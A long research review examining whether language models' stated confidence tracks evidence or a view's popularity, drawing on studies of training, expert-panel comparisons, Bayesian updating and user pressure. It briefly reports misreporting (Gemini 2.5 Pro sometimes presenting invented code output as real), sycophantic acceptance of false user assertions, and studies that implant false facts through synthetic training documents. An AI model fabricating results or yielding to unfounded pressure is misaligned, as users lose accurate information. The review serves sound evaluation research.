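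Researchers trained Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions about popular misconceptions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated grader, and from 32% to 58% according to human graders. Training on false answers lowered the automated score to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia did not improve truthfulness, so practice at answering questions did not explain the gain.

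But the model may have just learned to answer "no", which Joshi and colleagues acknowledge is often correct on TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the human-graded score only from 54% to 59%, a difference within the margin of error, while false training lowered it to 31%. So there is stronger evidence that training can make a model generally untruthful than that it can make one generally truthful.

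A second experiment used invented arithmetic operators to control which equations each agent wrote. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one as true. A small model learned from equations labeled with the agent who wrote them. In one version, two agents nearly always used the true meanings of all four operators, and a third nearly always used the false ones. When a new agent had used the true meanings of three operators, the model correctly predicted that it would also use the true meaning of the fourth.

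In the other version, each of the original agents was right about a different set of operators, so no group was truthful in general. The model now predicted that the new agent would use the false meaning of the fourth operator, because the most similar original agent had. The true meaning of every operator still appeared in the training text, but nothing linked the true meanings to a recognisable kind of writer.

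This explains how a model could favour a minority view if accurate writers hold it, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise accuracy. The researchers chose at random which meaning was true, and the model predicted false meanings for untruthful agents just as it predicted true ones for truthful agents. It had learned which agents resembled one another. If generally accurate writers share a mistake, the same process would favour the mistake.

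### A later test found little effect of source

Slocum and colleagues tested whether their synthetic documents implanted false facts better when they seemed to come from credible sources. They rewrote the documents to mention well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none. This made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic. Clear statements of the false fact and consistency between documents mattered much more than the documents' sources or how realistic they looked.

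This seems to contradict the results of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, but the two experiments gave the model different reasons to consider the source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used thousands of examples to teach the model that one source was wrong, whereas Slocum and colleagues relied on what the model had already learned about real institutions, and their documents all agreed. A source matters most when sources conflict, so a stronger test would train a model on credible documents that support one claim and a larger number of less credible documents that support a rival claim. Something similar happens with prompts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that repeating a less credible source could reverse models' preference for institutional sources, and two models in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) moved towards a source even when the prompt said that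 it was never right.

### Frequency, consistency, plausibility or source

No single factor dominated all the experiments, and the differences between them partly follow from what each training text allowed the model to learn.

| Experiment | What mattered most | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, random errors | Consistency: scattered errors lost probability to the correct answer | More errors still lowered the correct answer's share |
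| The same study, coherent errors | Frequency | Checks in the text may have favoured the correct answer |
| Churina and colleagues | Frequency in the new text | Facts learned earlier |
| Slocum and colleagues | Plausibility, consistency and enough repetition | Apparent credibility of the sources had little effect |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Source, once it was right about 95% of the time | The effect was small, and a source earned trust by agreeing with other text |
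| Joshi and colleagues, invented arithmetic | Source, when truthful agents formed a group | The model learned which agents were alike, not why they were right |

Contested questions most resemble the coherent errors. The Copenhagen and many-worlds interpretations of quantum mechanics each give consistent answers, so neither should lose probability merely because its supporters contradict one another. Both also have reputable supporters, so the source is a weaker guide than it is on questions about vaccines or superstitions. Frequency therefore has more influence on contested questions than on scattered mistakes.

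However, real writing on these questions includes arguments, experiments and replies to critics, whereas the coherent errors came with almost nothing that could count against them. The models that researchers trained from scratch were also tiny by current standards, with at most about 3 billion parameters. The implanted-fact studies used larger models, but with claims that had definite answers, which the original model had often already learned. All of these researchers measured token probabilities or the models' answers. None tested whether seeing a claim more often would also make a model state higher confidence in it.

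## Contested questions checked against panels of experts

Contested questions have no agreed answer to score against, so researchers have compared models' answers and stated confidence with those of expert panels. These comparisons can show whether a model becomes less sure when experts disagree. They are less useful for showing whether its confidence follows the evidence or the popularity of a view, because experts tend to disagree where the evidence is mixed, and the literature is then usually divided too.

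### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

One of the most detailed comparisons, *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026), uses data from the Clark Center's forum, formerly the IGM Economic Experts Panel, which polls prominent academic economists about policy. The economists rate their agreement on a five-point scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree" and their confidence from 1 to 10. The data cover 885 propositions and 45,983 responses from 2011 to 2026. Gürdal and Torul had fifteen models from five developers judge the same propositions. They told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked for a vote, one or two sentences of reasoning and a confidence rating.

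The models' average confidence was 7.47, compared with 5.78 for the economists. The table shows the economists and five of the models.

| | Mean confidence (out of 10) | Matched the economists' most common vote | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 5.78 | 52.4% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.74 | 63.6% | 0.061 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.49 | 58.9% | 0.101 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.04 | 61.2% | 0.192 |
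| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.98 | 56.8% | 0.232 |
| Grok 4.1 | 8.41 | 45.2% | 0.391 |

Gürdal and Torul call the match rate "accuracy", but acknowledge that this conflates agreeing with the main view with being correct. By this standard, the economists are wrong almost half the time, and a model that repeats the majority view scores better than an economist who has good evidence for a minority view.

The calibration error has the same problem. It is the average gap between confidence and the match rate, treating a confidence of 8 out of 10 as an 80% chance of matching the most common vote. Nobody asked the economists or the models to predict that vote. The most confident economists matched it less often than moderately confident ones, probably because some were sure of a minority view. Thirteen of the 15 models had a lower calibration error than the economists, but this doesn't make them better judges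 of economics.

### Why models match less often when economists disagree

Gürdal and Torul conclude that the models' apparent expertise depends on how densely the training text covers a question. They inferred this from two other results, without searching any training text.

The researchers measured a model's error as the distance between its vote and the economists' most common vote, and averaged this over the 15 models. Errors were slightly larger for recent propositions, but this trend shrank by about 74% and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for how divided and how uncertain the economists were. Each additional point in the standard deviation of the economists' votes was associated with 0.43 more points of error.

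But anyone's error would tend to rise as experts disagree more. If 90% of economists choose "Agree" on a proposition, a randomly chosen economist will match the most common vote 90% of the time. If 40% choose "Agree", 35% "Disagree" and 25% "Uncertain", the most common vote is the same, but a randomly chosen economist will match it only 40% of the time. In the actual data, two economists gave the same answer 46.5% of the time on the most settled third of propositions and 31.2% on the most contested third. The results would show that models have a particular weakness on contested questions only if the models' match rate fell by more than an individual economist's. Disagreement and uncertainty also explained only about 9% of the variation in error in the statistical model without controls for the field of economics.

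The second result is that Gemini 1.5 Pro's error jumped by 0.213 points (p = 0.028) for propositions published after its training data ends, while Claude 3 Haiku's error did not change significantly at its own cutoff. Gürdal and Torul read the jump as a sign of memorised precedents, which is plausible because the panel's results are on the public web and a model could have learned the votes themselves. But after the cutoff a model lacks the latest economic data and research as well as the latest opinions, so we would also expect a jump if its answers followed evidence. The test covers only two models, both old.

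They also found that most models agreed slightly more often with Nobel laureates than with other economists on the same proposition. They suggest that the training text gives extra weight to prominent people. That would be evidence that models follow popularity, but laureates may simply vote with the majority more often or abstain less. Based on the number of responses, the analysis appears to have included abstentions, which no model could match.

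Two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for two economists. Models from different developers agreed almost as often as models from the same one. Part of the gap between models and economists is because the models used fewer of the available answers. They chose "Agree" on about 60% of propositions on average, so two models that voted at random in the average proportions would match about 44% of the time, compared with about 28% for two economists, excluding abstentions. Even allowing for this, the models agreed more than the economists did. They may have learned from similar text or drawn similar conclusions from the same evidence. In either case, agreement among several models supports a view much less than agreement among the same number of economists.

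### What happens to confidence when experts are divided

Gürdal and Torul also tested whether models lowered their stated confidence when economists disagreed. They estimated that, on a scale from 0 to 1, confidence fell by 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.07 for Grok 4.1 with each additional point in the standard deviation of the votes. The standard deviation is 0.5 if half the panel chooses "Agree" and half "Strongly Agree", and 1 if half chooses "Agree" and half "Disagree". Claude's confidence would therefore be about 0.125 lower in the second case than in the first, and Grok's about 0.035 lower.

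Claude's falling confidence fits both the popularity and evidence hypotheses. A model that followed popularity would be less sure when the economic literature is divided, because neither side has a large share of the corpus, and a model that followed evidence would be less sure when the evidence is mixed. The economists' disagreement is a sign of both conditions, so the result can't show which hypothesis is right.

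Grok's nearly flat confidence fits neither hypothesis well and looks more like a style of answering. Grok 4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku used very little of the ten-point scale. The spread of ratings, measured as entropy, was 1.47 bits for Grok and 1.07 for Haiku, compared with 3.17 for the economists. Using two ratings equally often would give 1 bit, and using all ten equally often would give 3.32. However, a model that followed popularity could remain confident on a question that divides specialists if most of its training text took one side, as textbooks do with the Copenhagen interpretation. Testing this would require counting the texts on each side.

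It is also unclear what the ratings refer to when a model answers "Uncertain". Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that answer on about a third of propositions, and Grok 4.1 on fewer than 1%. A model could answer "Uncertain" and still give a high rating because it is highly confident that the evidence does not settle the question.

Models differed in how well their confidence predicted whether they would match the experts' most common vote. On the most contested third of propositions, each additional point of Grok 4's confidence went with a 16.5-percentage-point higher chance of a match. The increase was 7.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and less than half a percentage point for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. These figures show how well confidence ranks a model's answers, not whether it is too high overall. In some contested areas, especially finance and macroeconomics, average match rates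 fell sharply while average confidence stayed high.

On the most settled third of questions, confidence predicted little about accuracy for most models, and some were less accurate when more confident. Gürdal and Torul suggest that confidence is uninformative when the answer is obvious. The scoring may also contribute, because models almost never chose "Strongly Agree". Where that was the economists' most common vote, a model that confidently answered "Agree" counted as wrong.

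### Confidence labels in climate reports

Some expert bodies publish confidence levels for their conclusions, which researchers can compare directly with a model's. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many statements as low, medium, high or very high confidence. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, collected 8,094 such statements and tested whether models could identify the labels of 300 of them. GPT-4 chose the right label 44% of the time, or 47% after seeing four examples. Three people without expertise in climate science were right 36% of the time. The models tended to overstate the confidence level of statements the IPCC labels low or medium.

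GPT-3.5 distinguished the levels about twice as well for the one report published before its training data ended as for the two published afterwards. Lacombe and colleagues took this as a strong sign that the model was recalling text, although the reports also covered different topics.

Newer models did little better from memory. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct label for 48.7% of the statements. With web search it reached 89.3%, and they attributed the improvement to access to evidence. But the IPCC reports are online with the labels printed beside the statements. The study describes no step to keep the search from finding them, so the model may have looked up many of the answers.

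A model can also guess some of the labels from wording alone. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program that looked for words such as "suggest" and "very likely", and the program was right 40.7% of the time, more often than the three people. A much smaller network trained on the other IPCC statements reached 53.7%, higher than any large model scored without search. A model can therefore beat non-experts at this task without using any climate evidence.

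More reasoning didn't help consistently. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.7% with no reasoning, 45.0% with a small amount, 35.7% with a budget of 768 tokens, and 41.7% again at the maximum. With only 300 statements, the initial gain could be chance. The model's overconfidence rose from 6% to 21% as the budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens. These results are for a 2025 model, but they give a reason to doubt that longer reasoning automatically brings a model's confidence closer to that of experts.

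A similar test on the US National Climate Assessment shows why models' scores should be compared with a simple baseline. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) asked 19 open models to rate 770 claims. The experts had rated 53.9% of these claims "High", so a program that always answered "High" would score 53.9%. Given only the claim, Mistral-7B scored 52.9% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.5%. Gemma-3-270M, one of the smallest models, scored 54.2%, and its score was the same when the user said that researchers disagreed with the correct rating. It could have got both scores by giving nearly the same answer every time.

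Even a perfect score on these tests would not show whether a model's confidence follows the evidence for a view or its popularity. The IPCC bases its confidence levels on the quality and quantity of the evidence and on agreement among scientists, so a model that had learned only how much climate scientists agree could still get many of the levels right.

### Grades of medical evidence

Medical reviewers often grade the strength of evidence separately from the direction of a result, so medicine should offer a better test of whether models respond to evidence. In Tayebi Arasteh (2026), *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, 22 open models rated the evidence for clinical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Their median accuracy was 22.2%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, and the median correlation between their grades and the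 reference grades was about zero. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity was right about 47% of the time.

Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain information about evidence strength that their answers don't reflect. But always answering "low" would score 48.5%, slightly more than the typical classifier, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. The classifier did find some information, scoring 71.8 on a measure that gives each grade equal weight and where 50 is chance. However, most of that information came from the claims' wording, and it did not carry over to other medical topics or grading systems.

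The stated grades may also be unreliable partly because the models lacked the information they needed. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database that ranks trials with an automatic quality score. The models saw only a sentence about each trial's findings, without its size or design, so unless they recognised the trial, they had little basis for judging its quality. The experiment shows that these models' grades are unreliable when they see only the claim, but it does not show that they would ignore evidence they could see.

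*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions based on reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. The models read the abstracts or full texts of the studies behind each conclusion, then chose whether the treatment raised an outcome, lowered it, made no difference, had an uncertain effect or lacked sufficient data. DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models in the test, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time.

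The models' accuracy rose steadily with the certainty that reviewers assigned to the evidence. It also rose with the share of individual studies that pointed to the review's conclusion, although a language model, DeepSeek V3, judged what each study pointed to. As in economics, models matched experts best when the sources agreed. But here the models were given the sources, so thin coverage in the training text is not needed to explain their worse results on mixed evidence. This weakens Gürdal and Torul's inference about training-data density. Polzak and colleagues also found that every model was less sceptical of low-quality findings than the reviewers were, which suggests that the models' confidence does not follow the evidence closely.

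Experts also differ in their judgements of quality, so a model's score can depend on which panel it is checked against. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, models judged how likely trials were to be biased. Averaged across six specific judgements, they agreed with Cochrane's ratings 65.2% of the time and with those of a second group of reviewers 74.2% of the time.

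### How far a scientific finding applies

Models can also be further from the experts' view than the public is. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and two models (ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1) to rate one-sentence research conclusions, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." They rated how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was, both on five-point scales.

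The table shows how each group's ratings of such unqualified statements differed from those of laypeople.

| | Applies more widely | More credible |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The models' ratings were higher than those of laypeople, which were higher than those of experts, so the models do not appear to have adopted either group's view. The study does not show that the models were wrong, because it had no independent measure of how credible each finding was. All the conclusions came from leading journals, and some, such as the one about statins, have strong support. Each model's 50 chats are repeated samples from one system, so they are not equivalent to the separate opinions of 50 people.

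Another part of the study suggests that the difference is partly one of style. When asked how best to report a finding, only 6% of people preferred the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose it in 52% of its answers, explaining that hedging could dilute the message. DeepSeek, like most people, usually preferred "This study suggests". Both models nevertheless rated the conclusions as highly credible.

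### Philosophers and models

Evidence can settle few questions in philosophy, so agreement among models is more surprising there. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* summarises an experiment by the philosopher David Freeborn, who gave several models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a questionnaire about the main positions in philosophy. The models often agreed with one another where professional philosophers disagree. They also differed from philosophers on some questions. For example, they favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat.

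The models should have disagreed more if they were reproducing the range of opinion among philosophers. Popularity could still explain their agreement, because a model that always gives the most likely answer will repeat the majority view every time, even if the majority in its training text is narrow. That text also contains far more than professional philosophy. Freeborn noted that the models' answers resembled the views of effective altruists and Bayesian rationalists, two movements with a large presence online. He suggested training data and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) as possible causes.

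The instructions in the prompt also affect what a study measures. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), a language model impersonated each of 535 physicists and philosophers of science who had answered a survey about scientific realism, the view that successful theories describe the world as it really is. This measures how well a model can simulate a range of people, which is a different ability from judging the question. Gürdal and Torul's prompt also assigned a role, so their models may have been predicting what an academic economist would say.

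### What post-training adds

In the economics study, the economists chose "Strongly Agree" in 13.1% of their responses and the models in only 0.1%. This gap suggests that something other than the balance of opinion in the training text affects how models answer. Gürdal and Torul attribute the gap to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards answers people rate highly. They did not test this explanation, because all 15 models had been through post-training.

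The models were set to always give their most likely answer, which could explain some of the gap, because this would hide a "Strongly Agree" that was only slightly less likely than "Agree". The 13.1% also counts the votes of individual economists, some of whom hold stronger views than their colleagues. A closer comparison would be how often "Strongly Agree" was the panel's most common vote.

Gürdal and Torul argue that the models' written reasons were more extreme than their votes. For each proposition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five sample justifications, one for each possible vote. Software then measured how similar in meaning a model's reasons were to each sample, and converted the similarities into shares:

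share of vote *k* = exp(*s*ₖ/0.01) / sum of exp(*s*ⱼ/0.01) over all five votes,

where *s*ₖ is the similarity to the sample for vote *k*. By this measure, "Strongly Agree" had a share of 22.3%.

The formula is so sensitive that if a model's reasons have a similarity of 0.81 to the "Strongly Agree" sample and 0.80 to the "Agree" sample, the first gets about 2.7 times the share of the second. The method also seems to change which side some answers are on. The models voted for one of the two "agree" options 60% of the time, but those options got a combined share of only 46.5% when the method was applied to the models' reasons. The share for the two "disagree" options rose from 27.5% to 34.8%. If the reasons only expressed the same views more strongly, these totals should have stayed about the same. Gürdal and Torul report no matching analysis of economists' written reasons, so it is unclear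 how extreme those would look.

The same measure gave little sign that confidence came from the written reasons. In 12 of the 15 models, confidence had no significant relationship with how ambiguous the reasons were, though errors in the measure could hide a real one. The prompt also asked for the vote before the reasons, so the reasons may have justified an answer already chosen. An earlier experiment by Kumaran and colleagues found a signal about an answer's quality just after the answer ended, which suggests another possible source of confidence.

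Comparing differently trained versions of similar networks is a better way to study post-training. Koneru and colleagues compared two 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen family, one trained to follow instructions and the other trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They measured how widely each model spread its probability over the four confidence labels. The variance was between 0.067 and 0.093 for the first model and between 0.205 and 0.285 for the second. If the labels are numbered in order, a 91-to-9 split between neighbouring labels gives a variance of 0.08, and an even split between them gives 0.25. Different post-training can leave models of the same size and family very different in how certain they are about the same claims.

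Successive releases from one developer can also differ sharply. Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, average confidence on the economics propositions rose from 7.7 to 8.4, while the match rate fell from 59% to 45%. Gürdal and Torul think changes in alignment training are the likely cause, but they could not check how the two versions were trained.

These differences mainly concern how sure a model sounds. Pretraining may have more influence on which side it takes, since Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's positions on policy already matched its training text before post-training. Developers write rules for their assistants' behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A model trained to be even-handed about disputed policies might avoid "Strongly Agree" even where it had learned strong evidence for a claim. Researchers could measure how much of this restraint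 post-training adds by having the pretrained and post-trained versions of one model rate the same propositions.

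## Whether evidence can move a model away from the common view

In most of the comparisons with expert panels, the model received little more than a question. A more direct test puts evidence in the prompt and measures how the model's confidence changes. If confidence follows evidence, it should move in the right direction and by the right amount, even when the evidence counts against a popular answer.

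### How far evidence should move confidence

Bayes' rule says how large the change should be. It multiplies the odds on a claim before the evidence (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having diabetes, which is odds of 3 to 7, and then sees a high blood glucose reading. If 60% of people with diabetes have such a reading and 15% of other people do, the likelihood ratio is 4:

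3/7 × 0.60/0.15 = 12/7, a probability of about 63%.

A view's popularity can reasonably affect a model's prior. If a model starts at 5% because few people accept a claim, one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 should raise its confidence to 17%, and three independent pieces of that strength should raise it to 77%. A model that stayed near 5% would be failing to update on the evidence.

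### Which kinds of evidence change a model's confidence

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested the direction of the change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered questions from three sets, with or without a passage of text, and stated their confidence. The table gives GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

| Passage in the prompt | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
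|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Supports the right answer | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of the supporting passage | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Supporting passage, plus contradictions of half its sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Reaches the right answer by a guess or vague memory | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| Supports a wrong answer | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Concerns a different question | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Supporting passages raised confidence, and longer ones raised it more. In a separate test, both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were more confident when the evidence was more detailed, more recent, from a better source, or from a controlled experiment. A passage about a different question lowered GPT-4o's confidence by 6 points and GPT-3.5's by 14, though it should have had no effect.

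The models responded to self-contradictory passages almost as they did to purely supportive ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the correct sentences offset the false ones. Each self-contradictory passage contained about two correct sentences for every false one, so a model that only counted sentences would have responded the same way. A model that could already answer correctly without the passage, and was unaffected by the contradictions, would have done so too.

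The results for passages that supported a wrong answer are harder to interpret, because the researchers measured confidence in whichever answer the model gave. If a model switches from 90% confidence in the right answer to 90% confidence in the wrong one, its recorded confidence stays the same even though the evidence changed its view. Something like this may have happened to GPT-3.5 on mathematics problems. With misleading passages, its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3% while its confidence rose from 74% to 93%. To measure the effect of evidence, researchers need the model's confidence in the same claim before and after it sees the evidence.

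### Whether the change is the right size

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, measured confidence in the same claim twice. They gave seven models some of a patient's measurements, such as age and blood glucose, and asked whether the patient had diabetes. Then they revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked each model how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes. They judged each change in confidence against the model's own estimates, so a model could meet the standard while being wrong about medicine.

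No model's updated figure came close to the one Bayes' rule required. The typical gap ranged from about 24 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B, to about 50, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The abstract gives a maximum average gap of 30, but both could be correct, because the larger figures come from squared gaps, which give big errors more weight. For every model except GPT-4o, the updated figure also predicted the real diagnosis less well than the first figure, which the model had given with less information.

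These models had to answer with a single letter, so they had no chance to reason first. Pal and colleagues calculated confidence from that letter's token probability. The probability of a particular set of measurements is also hard to estimate, so some of the gap may come from poor likelihood estimates and not from the update itself.

Newer models update on evidence much better when they can reason first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave each model the prior probabilities and the full rules linking each class to the experimental results. After each result, the model stated how probable each class was. Without reasoning, all five models gave probabilities far from the correct ones, and by the end they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal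 reasoner did. With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the correct probabilities after any number of experiments.

In a harder version, no formula gave the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that the problem required a simulation, but when it could not run code, it sometimes reported invented output. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the ideal reasoner. The results of Pal and colleagues therefore no longer describe what models can calculate.

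But weighing evidence takes more than calculation. The protein task supplied the likelihoods, whereas to update on a new argument about a contested view, such as the Copenhagen interpretation, a model would have to estimate the likelihood ratio itself. Filbry and colleagues came closer to testing this with a game of twenty questions about animals, in which the model used its own estimates of how well each answer fitted each animal. With reasoning, the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. The game tested whether the model's estimates agreed with one another but did not check their accuracy.

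Their study also gives a reason to be careful with confidence figures from separate conversations. They asked three models about related future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% with critics, and checked whether the answers broke basic rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of two mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, most of the models broke the rules in more than half of the cases. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. A model can make its answers fit earlier ones in the same conversation, so a change in confidence between separate conversations may have nothing to do with evidence.

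### Opinions from experts and crowds

A prompt can also say who believes a claim, without saying why. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets, two factual and one asking for moral judgements. Each prompt added that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The groups had one, three, five or nine members, and the researchers made the group's answer right half the time.

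The models followed experts much more than anyone else, and larger groups had more influence. This table shows how often they gave the wrong answer when nine others had given it.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step factual questions | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgements | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Answers from friends influenced the models about as much as answers from language models did. The models also made mistakes when the prompt contained nobody else's answer. They got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong in that case, and adding answers from nine language models raised that error rate by only a few percentage points.

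In a second experiment, one person and one language model disagreed. The models seldom changed their original answers, but when they did, they moved towards an expert at least 81% of the time and towards a friend less than 40% of the time.

The opinions were right only half the time, so Bajaj and Tiganj call them uninformative. But the prompts they show do not mention this, and a model cannot infer it from a single question. Agreement among nine experts is usually good evidence, so following it is not necessarily a mistake.

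Their measurements also allow a rough check on whether the models deferred too much. On the reading questions, nine experts with the wrong answer shifted the log-odds of Llama 3.3 70B towards that answer by 7.97 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2,900. If the experts judged independently, each opinion would have to multiply the odds by about 2.4, which is the right amount for an expert who is correct 71% of the time. The same calculation for nine language models gives 60%, although all four models in the study got at least 87% of these questions right on their own. By this measure, Llama treated the experts as only moderately reliable and gave the other models too little weight, unless it allowed for their tendency to make the same mistakes.

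The reading questions came with a passage containing the relevant information, so the model already had most of the evidence an expert would use. An opinion could still show that the model had misread the passage, but it should count for less than it would without the passage. A model that reads the passage correctly but changes its answer because of the word "expert" is deferring to authority.

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave models evidence of reliability instead of a label. Two fictional villagers forecast the level of a river for 20 weeks, and the prompt showed every forecast and result. One villager was right 18 times and the other 10 times. If both outcomes are otherwise equally likely, a model should be about 90% confident in the first villager's next forecast and 50% confident in the second's, a gap of 40 points. The six models' actual gaps ranged from 15.5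 to 41.1 points, and four were below 30. All six used the record, but most gave it less weight than this simple calculation would.

Five of the models also gave the better forecaster more credit on hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens caused a fever. The gap was 18 to 30 points for these claims, compared with at most 6 for claims that spirits had caused the same events. People might reasonably disagree about how much skill with rivers should count on other questions, but the models' answers at least depended on how the record related to the claim, which is closer to weighing evidence than to following experts because of their title.

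### Repetition within a prompt

The river records differ in quality. A model that follows popularity might respond just as strongly to a claim that only appears more often. *Whose Facts Win?* shows this more clearly than the other prompt studies because it separates the number of sources from the number of copies. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models conflicting tables about invented people, places and organisations, with one table attributed to a government agency and the other to a social media user. They then strengthened the social media side in three ways.

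| Change to the social media side | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| A second user with an identical table | 33.9 points |
| The same user's table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| A second user named above the one table | 6.2 points |

The first and third changes both add a second source, so they should have similar effects. The second adds no source, so it should have no effect. Instead, the models responded mainly to the extra copy of the text, which reversed their usual preference for the government even though the duplication was visible.

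Telling the models not to be influenced by simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore their original preferences. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning, so a model that could first list its sources might do better. Schuster and colleagues distinguish their work from an earlier study by Wan and colleagues (2024), which examined how the relevance and style of evidence, but not its source, affect whether it persuades models.

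Repetition has a less consistent effect when nothing contradicts the claim. People tend to rate statements they have seen before as more true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, looked for this effect in four small models playing social media users. Each model saw five feeds of four posts, with one post repeated in every feed. It then rated the truth of that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers also collected ratings of importance, interest and sentiment to check whether any effect was specific to truth. They collected 336,000 ratings in total.

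Repetition affected the four models differently. Gemma 3 4B rated repeated statements higher only on truth. Qwen2.5 7B rated them higher on every scale, which suggests general familiarity. Llama 3.1 8B rated them slightly more true but lower on the other scales. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change, but its other ratings of the repeated posts were mildly sceptical. In the first three models, the increase in truth ratings was larger for statements that they had rated as less true when new.

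Bouleimen and colleagues asked models to act as social media users to test whether models are realistic stand-ins for people. A model that raises its rating might therefore be imitating a gullible user. Even so, the results suggest that language models need not be swayed by repetition.

### Pressure without evidence

A user who says "I doubt that" may give a model a little evidence that its claim is wrong. Suppose users object to wrong answers three times as often as to right ones. An objection should then lower a model's confidence from 90% to 75%, or from 60% to 33%. The model should keep the answer it was 90% sure of and reconsider the one it was 60% sure of.

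To test whether models defend their more confident answers more often, Pal and colleagues told them that their answers were incorrect. On a scale where 1 means that a model always does this and −1 means the reverse, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B had one of the worst results, scoring −0.89 on a set of short factual questions, where it gave up its most confident answers most readily.

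The problem varies greatly between models. *PARROT* (2025), a benchmark that tests how models respond to false assertions, found that GPT-4 often expressed higher certainty in the errors it adopted, while GPT-5 followed the assertions only 4% of the time. *BASIL* (2025) proposes asking models for a prior, an updated probability and the likelihoods that connect them, then using Bayes' rule to separate justified changes of mind from excessive ones.

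Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters would retreat from the scientific consensus on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution when the user sounded sceptical. Some questions asked for an established fact, and others contained a common myth for the model to correct. The user was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

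None of the models moved towards presenting the two sides as equal. On climate, Llama 3.1 8B used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen2.5 7B asserted it somewhat more but in a softer tone, and Mistral 7B hardly changed. Cheon also trained simple classifiers to detect the user's scepticism from each model's internal activity. Chance accuracy was 50%, and the classifiers were 100% accurate for Llama and Qwen but 72% accurate for Mistral. Cheon argues that Mistral seemed robust because its internal activity barely reflected the scepticism.

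The models were less steady on some subjects and in longer conversations. Llama corrected vaccine myths less firmly when the user was sceptical. As the user grew more sceptical about climate change over five turns, Llama stated facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly. Mistral began to assert the consensus more strongly, so it must have been responding to some of the scepticism by then.

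Cheon's results are not evidence that these models weighed anything. The user gave no new evidence, so a model had little reason to become more or less certain. Llama's firmer language could be a sensible way to answer a doubter or a learned reaction to scepticism. Cheon mostly measured wording, not stated confidence. Popularity and evidence also probably favour the same answer on all three subjects, so the results cannot separate their effects.

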